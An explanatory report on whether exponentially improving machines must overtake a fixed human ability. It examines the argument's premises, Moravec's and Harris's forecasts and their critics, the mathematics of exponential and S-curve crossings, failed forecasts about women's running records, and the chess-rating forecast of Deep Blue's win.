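# Must an exponentially improving machine overtake a fixed human ability?

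## What the argument says and what it assumes

People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that machines must eventually overtake humans at some task, however far behind the machines start, because machines improve at it by about the same factor every year while human ability stays about the same. The argument has no agreed name or single founding text. It appears in papers on the future of computing, in public talks and in writing on the dangers of AI, usually in a few sentences, and the people who use it seldom state all their assumptions.

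In this report, the human level is the score that a stated group of people reaches on a stated measure. Average adults, trained professionals and the best person in the world give different levels, and a machine may pass one of them long before another. A crossing is the moment when the machine's score passes the human level. A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same factor in each equal period, and its doubling time is the time it takes to double. A ceiling is the highest value that a measure can reach, whether physics, cost or the task itself sets the limit.

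### The inference and its five premises

The argument is that a machine's score on some measure will pass the human level if the score keeps growing exponentially, nothing caps it below that level, and the human level stays fixed. If the measure also captures what people want from the task, the machine will then do the task better than people do. And if the value of the work follows the measure, human work at that task will be worth less than before.

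1. Growth continues: the machine's score rises by the same factor in each equal period.
2. The ceiling of the measure lies above the human level.
3. The human level stays put.

These premises together give a crossing on the measure, and nothing more.

4. The measure captures the task.

With this premise added, the crossing becomes superiority at the task.

5. Value follows the measure.

Only with this last addition does the argument reach a conclusion about what human work is worth.

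The premises on growth and on the ceiling overlap, since a score that grows exponentially up to the human level cannot have hit a ceiling below it. It is still useful to separate them because the evidence for them differs. A record of past scores supports continued growth, but it may look perfectly exponential until shortly before the limit, so only knowledge of the physics, the costs or the task can show where a ceiling lies.

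People often move from one conclusion to the next without noticing the extra premise. A program that produces a thousand words a minute is faster than any living typist. To conclude that it also writes better, we would have to assume that speed measures writing ability, which it plainly does not. Even a program that did write better might not affect writers' incomes for years if using it cost more than hiring them.

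### Speed, scale and consistency

The argument suits tasks that people judge by speed, scale or consistency. Speed is the time per unit of work, such as the twenty minutes a translator needs for a page, and anyone with a clock can measure it. Scale is the amount of work done at once. A receptionist takes one telephone call at a time, while an automatic line may take thousands. Consistency is how rarely the work goes wrong. A pharmacy that hands out one wrong packet in every 10,000 is more consistent than one that hands out one in every 1,000.

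All of these have units, so a ratio between two scores means something. One machine can be twice as fast as another, but nobody knows what it would mean for a sense of humour to double. The argument needs such ratios because exponential growth is growth by a constant factor, and the growth premise is meaningless on a scale without them. Judges can rank essays or wines, but a ranking gives only an order. The judges' standards may also drift as they see more machine work, in which case the human level would not stay fixed.

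Machines also have a lot of room along these scales. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) put a person's general-purpose calculating ability at less than one instruction per second, and that of a low-end personal computer of 1990 at a million. He saw a similar advantage in scale, since animals learn individually, but a company can spend months or years training one speech program and then sell any number of fully trained copies.

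The trend in a machine's consistency depends on the unit used to measure it. The percentage of cases handled correctly cannot exceed 100, and a careful professional may already score 99.9. The number of cases between errors has no such ceiling. A machine that goes from one error in 1,000 cases to one in 100,000 has improved a hundredfold by this measure, but its percentage has risen by less than a tenth of a point. A forecaster plotting the same machine's progress will see a flattened curve if they use the percentage, but may see an exponential if they use cases per error.

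### Someday, by a date, or on every task

People use the argument to make different claims. The most modest is that the machine will someday overtake the human ability. Predicting when also requires knowing the present gap and the doubling time, and having some reason to think that the doubling time will hold. Claiming that machines will overtake humans on every task of this kind requires the premises to hold for each task, so a single task with a ceiling below the human level would make the claim false.

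Waiting cannot refute the someday version, because it names no year. Suppose a forecaster announced in 1970 that machines would one day fold laundry faster than people. If they had not done so by 1990, or by 2010, the forecaster could answer each time that the day had not come yet. A crossing in any year, though, would confirm the claim.

A critic can challenge the premises of the claim that a machine will someday overtake a human ability, for instance by showing that the machine's ceiling lies below the human level or that its growth has stopped for good. But because the claim sets no date, it can't be refuted by the machine's failure to overtake humans so far, and having gone unrefuted is no evidence for it. The claim is also of little use to anyone who has to decide this year whether to train more translators. A claim with a date is more informative because it can be shown wrong once that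 date passes.

### Who reasons this way

Moravec made the most ambitious version of the argument, which covered every human skill and gave a date. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because it does a job that robot vision programs also do. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, each of a million points. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or one movement, so making a million detections ten times a second takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching overall human behaviour would take 100 million MIPS.

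Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support because nobody had independently measured the share Kasparov could apply, and a different guess would have fitted a different estimate of the brain.

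Moravec thought the date that matters is when machines with enough raw power become cheap, not when they first exist. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his figure, but he saw no reason why anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what millions of people can do more cheaply. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. The premise about value matters here because a machine that matches people at a thousand times their price changes very little.

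The predicted date depends heavily on which period's doubling time the forecaster extends. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He put the power available to individual AI programs in 1998 at 500 MIPS. His estimate for the brain was 200,000 times higher, or between 17 and 18 doublings away. Those doublings would be complete around 2016 at 12 months each, around 2024 at 18 months, and around 2033 at two years. Moravec knew that engineers expected the growth to end, but he replied that experienced engineers had said the same in the mid-1970s, after which progress sped up.

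He illustrates the general claim with a flood rising over a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, already under water. Chess and theorem proving are foothills, and the peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which he expected the water to cover within another half century. The comparison assumes that growth in computing power alone improves machines at every task, and that no human ability is above the highest level machines can reach.

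In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris (2016) dropped both the date and exponential growth from the argument. He asked his audience to grant that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are not at or near the peak of possible intelligence, which is the ceiling premise. He defended the second assumption by arguing that intelligence is too valuable for people to stop improving machines, short of a catastrophe that destroyed civilisation. Given these assumptions, he said, the rate does not matter, since "any progress is enough". He dismissed the reassurance that superhuman machines are 50 or 100 years away as a non sequitur, which is consistent with his claim that machines will overtake humans someday.

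Taken literally, "any progress is enough" is false. A score that climbs from 50 to 75 to 87.5, halving its distance to 100 each year, improves forever but never reaches 100. Harris must also assume that the gains will not dwindle away before machines reach the human level. His point about the peak does not establish this, because it shows only that greater intelligence is possible, not that current progress will lead to it.

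Harris also argued that machines would pull far ahead through speed alone. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would do some 20,000 years of their work in a week. The arithmetic is right, since a million weeks is a little over 19,000 years. But the example assumes that the machine already matches the researchers in quality, so it shows how large the lead might be after machines overtake people and gives no reason to expect that they will.

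An even shorter version appears in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superintelligent AI. On this account, the book's case requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us, quickly or slowly. The phrase "until they surpass us" assumes that AIs will overtake humans, and this version offers no argument to a reader who doubts that improvement will go that far.

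*If Anyone Builds It* makes a more useful point about thresholds. In a nuclear reaction, adding a little uranium can smoothly raise the number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above one. The reaction peters out below one and runs away above it. If AI behaves like this, a smooth curve on some measure could go with abrupt changes in what the systems can do, and the practical consequences could come before or after the measured crossing. This possibility is a problem for the premises about measure and value, even where the curve itself is beyond dispute.

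### The first-step fallacy

The oldest objection concerns what counts as progress. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the phrase "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it against the AI researchers of his day. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes Dreyfus's definition of the fallacy as the assumption that work on computer intelligence has been inching along a continuum with AI at its end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards a moon landing. Admirers later called Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a first step, or a step, towards something far more general. Dreyfus thought that people who reasoned this way kept overlooking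 the obstacle of common sense.

The analogy of a monkey climbing trees to reach the moon makes two points. Trees have tops, so the monkey can climb only so high. Height above the ground is also a poor measure of progress towards the moon, because the rest of the journey requires different means. The objection therefore denies the ceiling premise for the methods of the day and denies that the measure captures the goal. It has much less force against a modest claim about a narrow task, because a monkey that only has to climb trees does make progress by climbing.

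Seymour Papert (1968) answered Dreyfus with mockery in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a memo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said the best difficulty Dreyfus had raised was that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. The joke has some substance, because engineers keep improving the speed of such arms, and an objection based on speed holds only while machines stay slow. It does not answer the point about common sense.

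Moravec offers a more serious reply, although he does not address it to Dreyfus. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers had to use cheaper and cheaper machines. On this reading, the field stalled because it lacked hardware, so the stall is little evidence about whether a continuum exists. This is a fair explanation of slow progress in those decades, but it does not establish that more hardware would have brought common sense.

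The comparison of humans and chimpanzees in the online material to If Anyone Builds It also suggests an answer to the monkey analogy. Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains but otherwise much alike, and they grew by small steps, yet some descendants of tree-climbing apes reached the moon. But nobody could have forecast the landing by plotting how high the apes climbed. The relevant change was in their brains, and the same material concedes that no one knows which change there was decisive. That concession helps Dreyfus as much as his opponents, because a continuum may well exist and a forecaster may still be measuring the wrong thing.

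### Exponential hardware and slower gains

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the growth premise. He argues against the claim that self-improving AI systems will soon be hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as an ordinary person, which is a stronger claim than that machines will overtake a fixed human ability. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but denies that their ability will grow fast enough, for long enough, to far exceed it.

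One of Thorstad's reasons bears directly on forecasts like Moravec's. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. He adds that the best circuits held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so anyone who thinks that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware must say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He invites defenders of explosive growth who dislike his measures to supply others that rise exponentially, and so far none has offered a plausible one.

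A score that gains the same number of points every year still eventually passes any fixed level, though later than an exponential one would. Such linear growth also doesn't refute Moravec's date outright, because he stated his target in computing power and did not need ability to grow in proportion to it. It does count against his broader remark that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the same pace as researchers' access to faster hardware.

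Whether growth counts as exponential also depends on the unit. The Elo rating, the usual points system for chess strength, is built so that a lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one. Equal yearly gains in points therefore multiply the odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor each year, so growth that is linear in points is exponential in odds. Thorstad could fairly reply that odds of winning are no better a measure of intelligence than points are. The length of task that AI systems can complete, which the research organisation METR tracks, is a more promising measure. If Anyone Builds It notes that it has followed a roughly exponential curve in recent years, though it may not capture the ability that people care about.

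The more serious part of the objection is that the linear gains may become too expensive to sustain. If each equal step in performance takes ten times the computing power of the last, five more steps take 100,000 times as much, and money may run out before computing reaches its physical limits. Thorstad points to the chip industry, where research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014 and only a vast increase in labour and capital kept progress on schedule. This worry doesn't apply if the human level is only a step or two away, but a level ten steps away may be too expensive to reach.

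He also warns against extrapolating curves in general. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and one well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. Projections now have it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good argument against predicting unlimited growth, but a forecaster in 1975 who had claimed only that population would pass 5 billion would have been right. Growth that eventually stops can still pass a fixed level first, and whether it does depends more on how near the level is than on whether the growth lasts forever.

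Some of Thorstad's critics think he looks for the growth in the wrong place. One commenter under *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of the paper on an online forum, argued that the research output of AI systems could grow faster than the difficulty of further improvement, and that a vast increase in intellectual labour would matter in practice even if no single system were orders of magnitude cleverer than a person. This claim is about scale, which has an agreed unit, unlike intelligence. But Thorstad's point about bottlenecks still applies. He notes that if a tenth of the parts of a process cannot go faster, the whole can become at most ten times faster. The same limit applies to Harris's example of a machine that does 20,000 years of work in a week. If a tenth of the researchers' time goes on waiting for experiments that faster circuits cannot speed up, the machine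 can do at most ten weeks' work in that week.

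## When a growing quantity reaches a fixed level, and when it does not

The premises about growth, the ceiling and the human level are all claims about curves, so we can work out exactly when they imply a crossing. This requires no mathematics beyond logarithms.

### The crossing formula

Suppose a machine's score starts at f0, somewhere below the human level H, and grows exponentially. After t years the score is

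f(t) = f0·e^(rt)

where e is about 2.718 and r is the growth rate, a positive number. At the crossing, f(t) equals H. Dividing both sides by f0 gives e^(rt) = H/f0, and taking natural logarithms gives rt = ln(H/f0). The crossing therefore comes at

t = ln(H/f0)/r

This is a finite time for any starting score above zero, however small, and any growth rate above zero, however slow.

A score that doubles every year has r = ln 2, or about 0.693. If it starts at 1% of the human level, H/f0 is 100 and ln 100 is about 4.605, so the score reaches the human level after about 6.64 years. As a check, six doublings take the score from 1% to 64% of the human level and a seventh would take it to 128%, so it reaches 100% during the seventh year.

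An error in the starting point usually changes a forecast less than an error in the growth rate. Suppose a forecaster puts the machine at 1% of the human level, with a doubling time of 12 months. If the machine is actually at 0.5%, the forecast is off by one doubling time, or a year. If the doubling time is actually 18 months, the wait is half again as long, almost ten years. Errors in the growth rate matter more when the gap is wider, which is why Moravec's date shifts by so many years with the doubling time.

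### Why the exponential only sets the date

A score does not need to grow exponentially to pass a fixed human level. A quantity is unbounded if, for every level, there is a time when the quantity exceeds it, so any unbounded score eventually passes the human level. A score that starts at 1 and gains one point a year reaches 100 after 99 years, compared with 6.64 years for the score that doubles every year.

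Growth can be far slower than this and still be unbounded. The mathematics magazine Plus describes a "harmonic" record for the 100 metres, which falls by smaller and smaller steps but has no lower limit. If the record starts at 10 seconds and improves by a tenth of a second in the first decade, a twentieth in the second, a thirtieth in the third and so on, it would take 1,236 centuries to drop below 9 seconds. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper bound, although it takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10.

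Linear gains like those Thorstad cites can therefore delay the point at which a machine reaches the human level, perhaps beyond any date that matters, but only an upper limit on the machine's ability can prevent it from ever getting there.

Harris's remark that "any progress is enough" fails for a score that halves its distance to a bound each year. With the bound at 1, such a score is 1 − 2^(−t) after t years. The machine passes a human level of 0.9 after 3.32 years, but it never reaches a human level of 1, because 2^(−t) never becomes zero.

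This example generalises to any score that only ever rises. The score must eventually pass the human level if it grows without bound or approaches a limit above that level. If the limit is at or below the human level, the score never passes it. How fast the score is rising today makes no difference.

### Error rates with a floor

Consistency works the same way upside down, since the machine has to get below the human error rate. Suppose its error rate after t years is

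e0·2^(−t) + c

Here e0 is the part of the machine's error rate that engineers can remove, which halves every year, and c is the part that remains however long they work. If p is the human error rate, the machine becomes more consistent than people after log2(e0/(p − c)) years, where log2 of a number is how many doublings it takes to get from 1 to that number. If c is equal to p or higher, the machine never becomes more consistent than people.

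Suppose that people get one case in 1,000 wrong (0.1%), and that the removable part of the machine's error rate starts at 10%. With no floor, the machine takes 6.64 years to reach the human rate. With a floor of 0.05% it takes one year longer, and with a floor of 0.09% it takes almost ten years in total. With a floor of 0.1% it never gets there. A forecaster could easily overlook a floor like this, because the floor has little effect on the date until it is close to the human rate.

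The source of the floor also matters. If a scanner sometimes produces a blank image, human readers will get those cases wrong too, so the human error rate already includes them. People also make other, avoidable mistakes, so p is higher than c and the machine can still pass them. A floor blocks the crossing only if it affects the machine more than it affects people, as when a sorting robot's camera confuses two shades of label that any worker can tell apart.

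Measuring consistency in cases per error does not remove the problem, because a machine with an error floor of 0.05% can never average more than 2,000 cases per error. After three years, the machine in the example handles about 77 cases per error, and an otherwise identical machine with no floor handles 80. A reader could not tell from those two figures that only one machine is heading for a limit.

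### Why early data do not show the ceiling

Growth that hits a limit usually slows down before it stops. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay on AI forecasting, uses the example of an epidemic. Cases multiply while nearly everyone can still catch the disease, then slow as fewer people remain to infect. The standard formula for such an S-curve is the logistic:

f(t) = K/(1 + ((K − f0)/f0)·e^(−rt))

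The curve grows at the rate r(1 − f/K), where K is the ceiling. This rate is almost r when f is far below K, half of r when f is half of K, and almost zero when f is near K.

Suppose three machines differ only in their ceilings. Each starts at a score of 1, with r = ln 2, so its score initially doubles in almost exactly a year. The human level is 100.

| Years | Ceiling of 80 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
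|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 23.1 | 31.9 | 32 |
| 7 | 49.5 | 126.4 | 128 |
| 10 | 74.3 | 929 | 1,024 |

The machine with a ceiling of 80 never reaches the human level. The one with a ceiling of 10,000 passes it after about 6.7 years, only days later than the machine with no ceiling. A forecaster asked after three years which of them will overtake people would see scores of 7.4, 8.0 and 8, respectively.

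Telling the curves apart is even harder when the forecaster does not know the growth rate and has to estimate it from the same scores. If the forecaster fitted an exponential to the first machine's scores at the start and after three years, its doubling time would be about twelve and a half months, and it would match the scores after one and two years to within 2%. The forecaster would then predict a crossing after 6.9 years, although this machine never crosses the fixed level.

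The logistic score equals the exponential one divided by 1 + f0(e^(rt) − 1)/K, so its percentage shortfall is roughly the score as a percentage of the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling the score is about 10% below the exponential, and at a hundredth it is about 1% below. If the scores are accurate only to within 10%, a machine at 8 would look much the same with a ceiling of 80, 100 or a million. Data from well below the human level therefore cannot show whether the ceiling lies just under that level or far above it.

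This is as much a problem for sceptics as for enthusiasts. The slogan that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve is true of physical processes, but it can't be used to predict when or at what height the curve will bend. Astral Codex Ten points to official forecasts that solar installations would level off, made year after year while installations kept growing, and to United Nations projections that birth rates were about to stop falling in countries where they kept falling. Forecasters now have the same dispute about S-curves fitted to AI data.

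For a trend that nobody understands, the essay proposes Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the essay's version, a trend that is a years old has a probability of a/(a + t) of lasting another t years. A seven-year-old trend therefore has a 22% chance of ending within two years, and a 51% chance of lasting the 6.64 years that yearly doubling takes to rise from 1% of the human level to the human level itself. The rule assumes that we are looking at a random moment in the trend's life. If people only start extrapolating a trend once it is steep enough to attract attention, they may be looking late in its life, when the odds of it continuing are worse than the rule implies.

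Better evidence about a ceiling has to come from knowing what drives the growth. In the forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a computational neuroscientist argues that AI will level off once it reaches human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". On this view, AI systems learn from what people have written, and once they have absorbed it, they must gain new knowledge by experiment, which takes time in the physical world. One commenter agrees that progress will follow an S-curve but expects it to level off far above people, because human brains are limited in speed and size. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, far more slowly than computers operate, and a human brain has to fit through the birth canal.

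A magnitude is a factor of ten, so the post's margin runs from a tenth of the human level, where the machine never overtakes people, to ten times the human level, where it does. The two arguments also suit different tasks. The commenter's point about neurons is a good reason to think that the ceiling on speed is far above the human level, but a much weaker reason to think the same about discoveries that depend on slow experiments.

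### A human level that moves

So far the human level has been fixed. Suppose instead that it grows exponentially at a rate h, from its present value H. The ratio between the two scores then shrinks at the rate r − h, and the crossing moves to

t = ln(H/f0)/(r − h)

If h is equal to r or greater, the machine never catches up.

Better training and tools can raise the human level. According to Men's Fitness' *Marathon world record* (2026), the men's record fell from 2:20:42 in 1952 to 1:59:30 in 2026. The average speed rose by about 18% in 74 years, or roughly 0.2% a year. If a machine started at 1% of the human level and doubled every year, human improvement at that pace would delay the crossing by about eight days. If the human level doubled every two years, the machine would take 13.3 years to reach it, twice as long as if the level were fixed.

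Changes in human ability matter most when the machine improves slowly. A machine that improves by 3% a year needs 156 years to close a hundredfold gap if human ability stays fixed, but 472 years if human ability improves by 2% a year. Most forecasts that interest people involve machines that improve much faster, so treating human ability as fixed is often a harmless simplification, provided that the machine keeps up its pace.

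Tools complicate the comparison more than training does because one of the tools may be the machine itself. Translators who can use a translation program can at least match it by accepting its output unchanged, so their best possible score rises whenever the program's does. A forecast that machines will overtake translators means little unless it specifies whether the translators may use the program. If people instead stop practising a skill because software does it for them, their ability falls, so h becomes negative and the crossing comes sooner.

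### The forecast that women would outrun men

In 1992, the physiologists Brian Whipp and Susan Ward forecast that women runners would catch up with men, and enough time has passed to check the forecast. In *Will women soon outrun men?*, a letter to *Nature*, they converted world records from each decade, at distances from 200 metres to the marathon, into average speeds and fitted a straight line to each series. The men's marathon speed had risen by 9.18 metres per minute each decade, and the women's by 37.75. At the shorter distances too, women's speeds were rising about twice as fast as men's.

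Two straight lines meet after a time equal to the gap between them divided by the difference in their slopes. For the marathon, Whipp and Ward's lines met in 1998, with men and women both projected to run 2:01:59. At the other distances where they could compare the sexes, the lines met in the first half of the twenty-first century. They admitted that this seemed improbable, since none of the women who held these records could have met the men's qualifying standard for the 1992 Olympics. They replied that the men's and women's rates of improvement were strikingly different.

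The predicted crossing did not happen in 1998. The men's record is now 1:59:30, which Sabastian Sawe ran in London in April 2026, taking 65 seconds off the previous record, according to World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026). The women's record, which Ruth Chepngetich ran in Chicago in 2024, is 2:09:56, or 8.7% longer than the men's. It still stands despite her later doping ban because her positive test came five months after the race, according to NBC Sports' *Fotyen Tesfay runs second-fastest women's marathon in history* (2026). A man beat the predicted crossing time in 2018, but no woman has done so yet.

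The forecast failed because it assumed that women would keep improving at the same rate, and they did not. It would have failed even if men had stopped improving. The men's record was 2:06:50 when the letter appeared, and no woman has beaten that time yet. Traced back from the predicted crossing, the women's line gives a time of about 2:11 for January 1992, but no woman ran that fast until the 2020s.

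Signs of a slowdown appeared before Whipp and Ward's letter. Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, reports that the gaps between men's and women's world records had essentially stopped narrowing in the 1980s. Another study, of the 100 best men and 100 best women from 1980 to 1996, found men about 11% faster in both the 1,500 metres and the marathon, with little variation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Running, ‘La Difference’ May Be Genetic, Study Suggests*. Whipp and Ward's straight line averaged this slowdown with decades of rapid gains.

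Those gains came because the sport opened up to women, which could happen only once. The review *Physiological Basis of Sex Differences in Human Performance and Exercise‐Associated Pathology* reports that the women's marathon record has improved by 25% in the 55 years since organisers first let women compete at the distance. Most of the improvement in women's performance came in the early decades of competition, and the Olympics had no women's marathon until 1984. When many more women start to run, the fastest of them will be much faster than before. The role of this one-time change was a reason to doubt that the record would keep improving so quickly.

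Rohrer attributes Whipp and Ward's forecast to researcher bias and accuses them of ignoring the plateau. The charge of bias goes further than their letter supports. They wrote that they extrapolated "despite the potential pitfalls", and that only the future would show whether progress was slowing. They were wrong about the second point, because the slowdown was already visible in the records of the previous few years.

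The women's record did overtake some fixed levels. It is faster than the men's records of 1952 and 1960, which were 2:20:42 and 2:15:16, but 20 seconds slower than the men's record of 1967. Someone who predicted in the 1970s that women would one day beat the men's time of 1960 would have been right, but the same prediction about the 1967 time would not have come true yet. Whether a forecast succeeds can therefore depend on the exact level chosen, even when the levels are only a few minutes apart.

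### The 2156 Olympics

*Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?* (Tatem, Guerra and colleagues, 2004) repeated Whipp and Ward's exercise for the 100 metres. Andrew Tatem told HealthDay, in *Women Will Outsprint Men at 100 Meters -- Maybe*, that the 1992 letter was one of the team's inspirations. The team plotted the winning times of Olympic finals over the previous century and tried a range of curves, but none fitted significantly better than a straight line. The men's and women's lines met at the 2156 Games, with projected winning times of 8.079 seconds for women and 8.098 for men.

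The 95% confidence interval for the crossing date ran from 2064 to 2788, because the two lines are nearly parallel. The women's line falls by about 0.017 seconds a year and the men's by about 0.011, so the date comes from dividing the gap between them by a difference of only 0.006 seconds a year. A tiny change in either slope moves the crossing by decades. When Calling Bullshit's *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times* added the results of three later Games, the new lines crossed more than eighty years later than the old ones.

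This interval assumes that winning times follow straight lines. In a published reply, reprinted by Calling Bullshit, the statistician Kenneth Rice pointed out that the same analysis predicts winning times below zero in about 2636. A line that stands at 8.079 seconds in 2156 and falls by 0.0168 seconds a year reaches zero about 480 years later. The model also gives a winning time of 40 seconds for 100 metres at the first ancient Olympics in 776 BC.

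The prediction for 2156 could still be defended, despite the absurd results for 2636, if there were independent reason to think that sprinters could reach 8.1 seconds. A population forecast, for example, can be right about the next billion people and wrong about a later rise to infinity. But *Projected sprint performances are biologically unreasonable* (De Konig, Seiler and Foster, 2005) modelled how sprinters produce and lose power and found that the projected times were beyond what bodies could plausibly do. The power needed to overcome air resistance rises with the cube of speed, so running the distance in 8.1 seconds instead of 9.7 takes over 70% more power against the air alone.

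Recent Olympic results have not followed the lines either. The women's Olympic record for the 100 metres is 10.61 seconds, set in 2021, according to Surf Wiki's *100 metres at the Olympics*, but Tatem and colleagues' line gave 10.57 for 2008. Usain Bolt's 9.63 in 2012 was slightly faster than their line for men, but the winning time in 2024 was 9.79, according to Track & Field News' *Olympic Men's 100*, when the line gave about 9.55. A few finals are weak evidence, since each is a single race, but so far the times look more like a curve that is levelling off than a straight line.

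The obvious repair is to fit a curve that approaches a limiting time but never passes it. *Universality, Limits and Predictability of Gold-Medal Performances at the Olympic Games* does this and concludes that women will always be slower over 100 metres, with the gap settling at about 14%. That figure is doubtful, because *Expanding the Gap* puts the gap between the men's and women's world records at 9.5%, and the gap between the top 20 of each sex at no more than 11% in any year from 2001 to 2020. The first paper also acknowledges that the women's limit is poorly determined, because it rests on only 19 Olympic finals, and that the data would fit even an unrealistic limit.

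## Chess: a crossing date read off the ratings

In the late 1980s, chess programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year and the best human players almost none. Dividing the gap between them by 45 gave a crossing date of about 1998. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match. No other forecast in this report came as close to the right date. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, who says he made the calculation at the time, has often cited it as a success.

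### The rating scale and the sum

Chess players measure their strength with Elo ratings, which depend only on results. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. In the standard formula, which Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* sets out, a player whose rating is x points above the opponent's can expect to score this share of the points:

p = 1/(1 + 10^(−x/400))

Two players with equal ratings are each expected to score half the points in their games. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent is expected to score just under 76%, and one rated 440 points higher about 93%. After each event, players who scored more than the formula predicted gain rating points, and those who scored less lose some. A program can therefore enter human tournaments and earn a rating on the human scale, which it can raise only by doing better against people. This makes the rating hard to dispute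 as a measure of skill at winning chess games.

Hans Berliner led the team behind HiTech, a chess machine at Carnegie Mellon University. In *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988), he traced computer chess ratings back to MacHack-VI, the first program to play well enough for a rating, which was rated about 1,440 in 1966–67. Programs from Northwestern University reached about 1,900 in the 1970s, and Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Labs, later reached 2,203. HiTech had 2,359 by July 1986 and an estimated 2,405 by July 1988. The gain was 965 points in 22 years, which Berliner rounded to 45 a year. He wrote that a computer would be world champion by 1998 if the pace continued.

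The sum is easy to repeat, taking 2,800 as the champion's rating:

| Starting point | Machine's rating | Gap | Years at 45 points a year | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1986 | 2,359 | 441 | 9.8 | spring 1996 |
| July 1988 | 2,405 | 395 | 8.8 | spring 1997 |
| September 1992 | about 2,600 | about 200 | 4.4 | early 1997 |

Kurzweil's date of 1998 comes from putting the rating of 2,359 in 1988, two years after HiTech had reached it.

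Berliner needed some luck to get the exact year right. HiTech had an American rating and Kasparov an international one, and Regan notes that the two scales have drifted apart. A gain of 35 points a year from July 1988 would have put the crossing in late 1999, and a gain of 55 would have put it in 1995. These errors are still small, because the remaining gap was less than half of what programs had already gained. Berliner extended 22 years of data by ten years, whereas the forecast for the 2156 Olympics extended a century of data by a century and a half.

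A forecast based only on the latest results would have been worse. HiTech gained only 46 points between July 1986 and July 1988, and at that pace the crossing would have come in about 2005. Berliner blamed the slowdown partly on a year lost to rebuilding the machine and partly on its opponents. Players had at first thrown away winning positions against it, but by 1988 about a third refused to face computers, and most of the rest came prepared. Some had collected and studied all the HiTech games they could find. Players had become better at beating HiTech, although their general level had hardly changed.

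Kurzweil's own forecast is harder to establish than Berliner's. In *Our Concept of Ourselves*, a passage from his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil expected a computer to defeat all human players within "one or two decades". Reason's review of the book, *Programs for the Future*, gave the forecast as 15 years. In *A Formula for Intelligence* (1992), Kurzweil did use the figure of 45 points a year, and concluded that computers would overtake all human play in a few years. In a talk printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said he had reached the date of 1998 another way, from the number of moves ahead a champion must look and the speed of special-purpose computers. Berliner's article is better evidence that somebody published the date in advance.

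### Forecasts with no trend behind them

Thirty years earlier, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, had also given a date. In a 1957 lecture, published the next year, they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their reasons. One program could find proofs of theorems, another could learn to tell the letter O from the letter A, and a third played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Several others could play rudimentary chess. Simon and Newell based the forecast on these programs and on the speed of research, without measuring how fast chess programs were improving.

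The ten-year forecast that a program would be chess champion by 1967 could hardly have been based on a trend, since a trend needs at least two points. A chart in Moravec's *Agony to ecstasy* (1998) shows machine chess rising from a rating of 800 in 1956 to above 2,700 in 1997, an average gain of about 46 points a year. To be champion by 1967, programs would have had to gain about 190 a year. When the ten years ended, the best program, MacHack-VI, played at the level of a modest club player.

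Simon never withdrew the forecast. When a philosopher asked him for its source, in an email exchange headed *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called it and the three predictions he had made with it "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He added that in the same position he would make them again for the same reasons. Computers did eventually win at chess, but thirty years later than he had predicted.

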